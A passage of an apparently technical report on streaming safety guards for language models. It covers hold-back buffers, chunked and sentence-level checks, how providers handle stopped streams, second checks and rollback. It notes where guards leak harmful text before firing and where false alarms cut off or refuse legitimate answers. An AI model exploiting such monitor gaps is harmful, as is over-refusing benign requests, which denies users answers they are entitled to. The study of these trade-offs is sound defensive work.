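A hold-back buffer lets the model run ahead of the display. The service keeps the newest B tokens to itself and shows a token only after the model has produced B more without a stop. If the model writes v tokens a second and the guard fires D tokens after the onset,

added wait = B / v seconds

leaked text = max(0, D − B) tokens

If a model generates 50 tokens a second, holding back the latest 50 tokens delays the first word by one second. The text then appears at its usual speed, one second behind the model. When the answer ends, the service can release the last 50 tokens together, so the user gets the complete answer no later than they would without the delay.

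If a guard fires 10 tokens after the onset, 10 tokens leak without the 50-token buffer and none leak with it. If it fires after 80 tokens, the buffer cuts the leak from 80 to 30. If it never fires, the buffer makes no difference. The three guards that Zibakhsh and colleagues timed had median delays of 5 to 17 tokens, so even a 20-token buffer, which adds 0.4 seconds, would cover the typical answer they caught, but not the ones they were slowest to catch.

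Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for services that can't tolerate any leaked text on the most severe subjects. If a service buffers every answer, every user waits. In the earlier example, the guard stopped 950 harmful answers out of one million. A one-second buffer would add about 278 hours of waiting across all users, or 17 to 18 minutes for each harmful answer stopped. Nobody would wait more than a second for an answer, though.

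The buffer moves the cut 50 tokens back, but it doesn't prevent false alarms. The user would see none of the bleach answer, which has only 17 tokens. In a longer answer, the discarded text would usually include the phrase that set off the guard, so the fragment would be shorter but less likely to end on a dangerous statement.

A service can use the same buffer to wait for more evidence. If it waits W tokens after the first alarm before deciding,

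leaked text = max(0, D + W − B) tokens

If the buffer holds 50 tokens and the guard fires after 10, the service could keep checking the score for another 40 tokens without leaking anything. In the bleach answer, two more tokens would have been enough. A guard like HaloGuard 2.0, whose verdict is final once it fires, would need a different stopping rule for this to help.

### Checking text in chunks

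Commercial tools often hold text back in chunks. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes how this works in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to applications built on language models. By default, the toolkit checks the complete answer before the user gets any of it. If the developer turns streaming on, three settings matter:

- `chunk_size` is the number of tokens the toolkit collects before it runs a check. NVIDIA suggests 200 to 256 where the check needs a lot of context. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but the guard may miss harm that is spread over two chunks.
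- `context_size` is the amount of earlier text the guard gets along with the new chunk, 50 tokens by default.
- `stream_first` determines whether the user gets the tokens before the check or after it.

NVIDIA's example configuration uses chunks of 200 tokens and turns on `stream_first`, which shows text to the user before checking it. At 50 tokens a second, a chunk takes four seconds to fill, so harmful text at the start of a chunk can be on the screen for four seconds before the check begins. With `stream_first` off, the user waits four seconds for the first word. Chunks of 128 tokens would shorten both times to about 2.6 seconds.

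When a check fails, NVIDIA's toolkit puts an error message with the code `content_blocked` into the stream. NVIDIA warns that the objectionable text may already have reached the user, and leaves the application to handle this. In the same article, NVIDIA claims that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content out of partial answers, but this can be true only when `stream_first` is off.

The short context could also cause false alarms. Suppose an answer quotes a scammer's message as a warning, and the sentence explaining this comes 300 tokens before the quote. The guard would receive the message without the explanation.

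Amazon's Bedrock agents check much more often, by default every 50 characters, or about 12 tokens (AWS, *StreamingConfigurations*, 2026). An answer of 2,000 characters then needs 40 checks. An interval of 500 characters would reduce that to four, but the text would arrive in larger bursts.

### Releasing one sentence at a time

SentGuard, built by Yu and colleagues, uses sentences as its chunks. A buffer collects tokens until punctuation marks the end of a sentence. The guard then judges the request and the whole answer so far while the model writes the next sentence. If the guard finds the text safe, the service shows the user the buffered sentence. Otherwise, the service can stop the answer before the user sees that sentence.

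This would save the bleach answer, because its 17 tokens form a single sentence and the guard would first check it with the warning included. The shortened paracetamol advice would also keep its daily limit, which is in the same sentence as the dose. The answer about antibiotics could still be cut off before it corrects the myth.

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a dataset they built from 62,000 complete and partial conversations covering eight categories of harm. Some of the conversations pair a safe and an unsafe answer to similar requests, and others come from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. The researchers cut the answers at sentence boundaries, labelled each prefix safe, uncertain or unsafe, and recorded its risk level and any categories of harm. They took more prefixes from around the first unsafe sentence, where the guard needs the most training.

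They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, first on complete conversations and then on complete and partial ones together:

L = L_full + λ · L_prefix, with λ = 4

The two terms measure the guard's errors on complete conversations and on prefixes. Training on prefixes helped the guard flag many more harmful answers early. On WildGuardTest, a guard trained only on complete conversations flagged 61.3% of harmful answers within two sentences, and the final version flagged 88.7%.

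Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. SentGuard has an advantage on one of the five, StreamSafe's test set, so the table gives averages over the other four.

| Guard | Harmful answers flagged at sentence 1 | Flagged by sentence 2 | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 86.5% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 81.0% | 84.7% | 16.6% |
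| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 78.3% | 84.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 62.3% | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 75.2% | 20.5% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 58.6% | 65.0% | 7.7% |

Yu and colleagues argue that token-level guards often raise false alarms because they judge text with too little meaning in it. The results don't show this for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the only token-level guard in the comparison. It flagged about as many safe answers as SentGuard but was slower to flag harmful ones.

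The sentence buffer hides only the sentence that triggers the guard. If an answer is harmful from the start and the guard reacts at the second sentence, the user has already seen the first. By these averages, SentGuard would have shown exactly one sentence of about 4% of the harmful answers, and more than one sentence of about 9%.

To estimate the delay, the researchers replayed test answers at different speeds. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model pauses for every check, the delay is 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If it keeps writing during the checks, only the last one delays the end of the answer, so the delay is 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a 10-token chunk in 31 milliseconds, faster than the guard can check one, and the delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

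These figures measure how much later the answer ends. The first word also appears later, because the user has to wait for a whole sentence. At 50 tokens a second, a 10-token sentence takes 0.2 seconds to write. Sentences in FineHarm's harmful answers average about 27 tokens, which would take more than half a second. A block of code with little punctuation could take much longer.

Faster hardware would reduce only part of this delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a chip they have designed but not yet manufactured could return a guard's verdict in a millisecond or less. Sixteen checks would then add at most 16 milliseconds, even if the model paused for each one, but the user would still wait for the model to finish the first sentence.

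### How the large providers handle a stopped stream

Providers differ in whether they check text before showing it and in what they return after stopping an answer. The main sources are the documentation from Anthropic and AWS, Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Google's *Safety settings*, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* and OpenAI's guide to safety checks.

| Service | What happens when a check fails |
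|---|---|
| Anthropic | The stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", a category and an explanation. The response includes the text so far. |
| OpenAI, extra checks on users who may be breaking the rules | The check runs before streaming begins. If it fails, no tokens appear. |
| Microsoft Azure, default | The filter checks each chunk before the user gets it. A blocked chunk is replaced by an error. |
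| Microsoft Azure, asynchronous | The user gets tokens at once. The stream ends with the finish reason "content_filter", but harmful text may already be on the screen. |
| AWS Bedrock, default | The guard scans each chunk before the user gets it. |
| AWS Bedrock, asynchronous | The user gets chunks at once. After the guard finds a problem, it blocks later chunks. |
| Google, Gemini API | An error with the code "safety" arrives as an event in the stream. The API doesn't return the blocked content. |
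| Google Cloud | The response gives a finish reason, such as "PROHIBITED_CONTENT", and its content field is empty. |

Microsoft promises that in asynchronous mode the signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the filter for copyrighted text stops the answer. The alert covers 991 characters, and the service had already sent all of them.

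Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. Amazon's asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information such as phone numbers, because the user gets the text before the guard has scanned it.

OpenAI also publishes a toolkit for developers who want to add their own checks. By default, the toolkit completes every check before showing any output, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. Developers can instead stream the output immediately, which OpenAI labels "less safe".

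A stopped answer still costs the developer money. Microsoft charges for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it. Anthropic also charges for output up to a refusal, according to *串流拒絕*, a May 2026 Chinese version of its guide to streaming refusals.

### Taking back text already shown

The application can delete a stopped answer from the screen. According to the reply on Google's forum, the Gemini chat app erases the whole response so far and tells the user that it can't answer. Microsoft advises developers who use its asynchronous mode to remove text when a late signal arrives. Its alerts give approximate start and end positions for the text they apply to, so an application could try to delete only that part.

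Removing leaked text from the screen can keep a reader from seeing most of it, because models write faster than people read. About 190 words can appear in the five seconds that Microsoft's filter may need, and someone who reads four words a second will have read only about 20 of them when the text disappears. Twenty words are still enough for an address, and a person who wants the rest can record the screen. A program that receives the stream can save every token as it arrives.

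After a false alarm, withdrawing the text can remove a misleading fragment, but it can also remove correct advice, as in the drain-cleaner example, perhaps while the user is reading it.

### A notice or a safe ending

A service can add a notice telling the reader that the text is incomplete, which takes almost no work. The application first has to recognise that the guard stopped the answer. Anthropic points out that a refusal arrives as a successful response, not as an error, so monitoring that counts only errors won't detect it. An application that ignores the stop reason will present the fragment as a finished answer.

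In September 2025, Anthropic returned no message with a refusal, so developers had to write their own. The current interface adds a category and an explanation. The example in Anthropic's documentation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." After a false alarm, a security engineer would read that a legitimate question was dangerous. Nothing in the message indicates that the text above it may lack a qualification.

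OpenAI is more careful about blame in its notices. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that the company thinks the user broke its rules. One of the messages OpenAI lists, "This content can't be shown", contains no accusation, but if it appeared below a fragment, the reader wouldn't know whether to trust the fragment.

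A better notice for a fragment might read, "An automatic check stopped this answer early. The missing part may change the advice." If the results of the jury experiments by Brenner and colleagues also apply to chatbots, prompting readers to consider what might be missing could work even better than only telling them that something is.

The service can also replace the rest of the answer with safe text, which Lenin and colleagues list among the actions an application can take after a flag. In the earlier conversation about suicide, a fixed ending with a crisis line number would give the person what they most needed from the missing part. Fixed text works less well for the paracetamol advice because it can't contain the right limit for every medicine, but it can tell the reader to check the packet before taking anything.

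There is little evidence on how users react to these options. Studies of these systems mostly measure waiting time and use language models to grade the answers. They don't test a fragment, a blank screen and an explained stop on real readers, so they can't show which one people understand best or whether people would trust the service afterwards.

### A second check before stopping

After a first alarm, a service can pause the display while a slower, more accurate guard examines the text, then either continue the answer or stop it. OpenAI does something similar for some requests about biology and cybersecurity. It says the answer continues after the check if it can be given safely, and otherwise the product may not return it. While users wait, OpenAI may offer them a retry with a faster model that is less able to handle complex requests.

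The second check corrects false alarms without changing the answer. In the example of one million answers, suppose it clears 75% of the benign answers that the first guard stopped and wrongly clears 5% of the harmful ones. FreoStream's verifier reduced false alarms by about 75% on answers from GPT-4o.

| | After the first guard | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped | 950 | About 902 |
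| Benign answers stopped | 4,995 | About 1,249 |
| Share of stops that are right | 16% | 42% |

The service saves about 3,750 legitimate answers and lets about 48 more harmful ones through. Only 0.6% of all answers need the second check, so a five-second check adds an average of 0.03 seconds per answer. But most of the people who have to wait are asking legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

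Tokens that have already left the buffer stay on the screen, so a second check does nothing about text leaked before the first alarm.

### Rolling back and writing a new continuation

With rollback, the service deletes the flagged text and has the model continue in another direction. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, combine this with a hold-back buffer of 40 tokens:

1. Every 20 tokens, the guard checks the whole answer, including the hidden part.
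2. If the guard finds it unsafe, the service deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the model to its state before it wrote them.
3. The model writes 40 new tokens, with some change to how it generates them.
4. The guard checks the result. The service tries up to five times.

One possible change in step 3 is contrastive decoding, which makes tokens less likely if an uncensored version of the model favours them. Hu and colleagues first applied it to every token of every answer. At full strength, it cut the share of harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. (The score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged better than its own.) When they applied it only after a rollback, 4.57% of answers were harmful and the overall quality score was 49.6.

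The paper's own method, introspection, did slightly better. The model receives the request, its answer so far, and an instruction to criticise that answer, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This self-criticism fills the empty buffer and becomes part of the answer, and the model continues from there. The share of harmful answers fell to 4.53%, with a quality score of 56.0.

The user doesn't see the deleted tokens but does see the apology, so Hu and colleagues are only partly right to describe the process as invisible to the user. A user may read half an explanation and then, suddenly, an apology for having given it.

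Users waited for an average of 57 tokens, of which 40 were the initial buffer and 17 correspond to 0.43 rewrites per answer. If the service had rewritten only the 12.28% of answers that were originally harmful, each would have needed about 3.5 rewrites. It seems more likely that the guard also triggered rewrites of answers that would have passed the final safety test.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests the same system with Qwen3Guard-Stream as the guard, so a full language model doesn't have to reread the answer at every check. Qwen3-4B generates the answers, with and without visible reasoning. Two judges, a large Qwen model and WildGuard, measure how many answers are safe.

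| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe according to the Qwen judge | 47.5% → 85.7% | 43.8% → 72.0% |
| Safe according to WildGuard | 64.7% → 95.7% | 59.0% → 88.9% |
| Quality score | 50.0 → 66.4 | 58.1 → 67.8 |
| Average wait | 70.1 tokens | 101.0 tokens |

At 50 tokens a second, the waits are about 1.4 and 2.0 seconds. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cites the higher quality scores as evidence that improving safety didn't reduce quality. But these scores are weak evidence about legitimate answers. The safety scores without rollback are identical to those in another experiment in the report, which used 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 benign ones, so the test set was presumably the same. If the judge rates a polite refusal above a harmful answer, the average will rise even if rollback makes some of the benign answers worse.

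Rollback doesn't restore a legitimate answer after a false alarm. Before the alarm, the model was drawing its next tokens from

p( · | x, y₁ … yₙ)

where y₁ … yₙ is the text the user has already seen. After introspection, it draws them from

p( · | x, y₁ … yₙ, apology)

The apology makes a refusal more likely, but the instruction that produces it describes the user's request as harmful. A nurse who asked about overdose thresholds would get the start of an explanation and then an apology for it.

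Leaving out the apology and sampling again wouldn't bring the answer back either. If the model always picks the most probable token, it will write the same text and set off the guard again. If it samples at random, the service will keep the first continuation that passes the guard. In the answer about bicycle locks, the sentence about bolt croppers set off the guard, so a continuation that passes may recommend the Alder without mentioning its weakness. The reader would then get a complete answer with the wrong conclusion and, unlike with a fragment, no sign that the guard had stopped an earlier version.

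The rollback in CARE discards the deleted tokens. To restore the original answer, the service would have to keep those tokens and release them if they passed a second check.

Anthropic recommends sending a refused request to another Claude model, because the same model will usually refuse it again. For someone with a legitimate question, the second model's answer may well be more useful than a fragment. But it is a new answer, so even a good one wouldn't show that the first answer's meaning was preserved.
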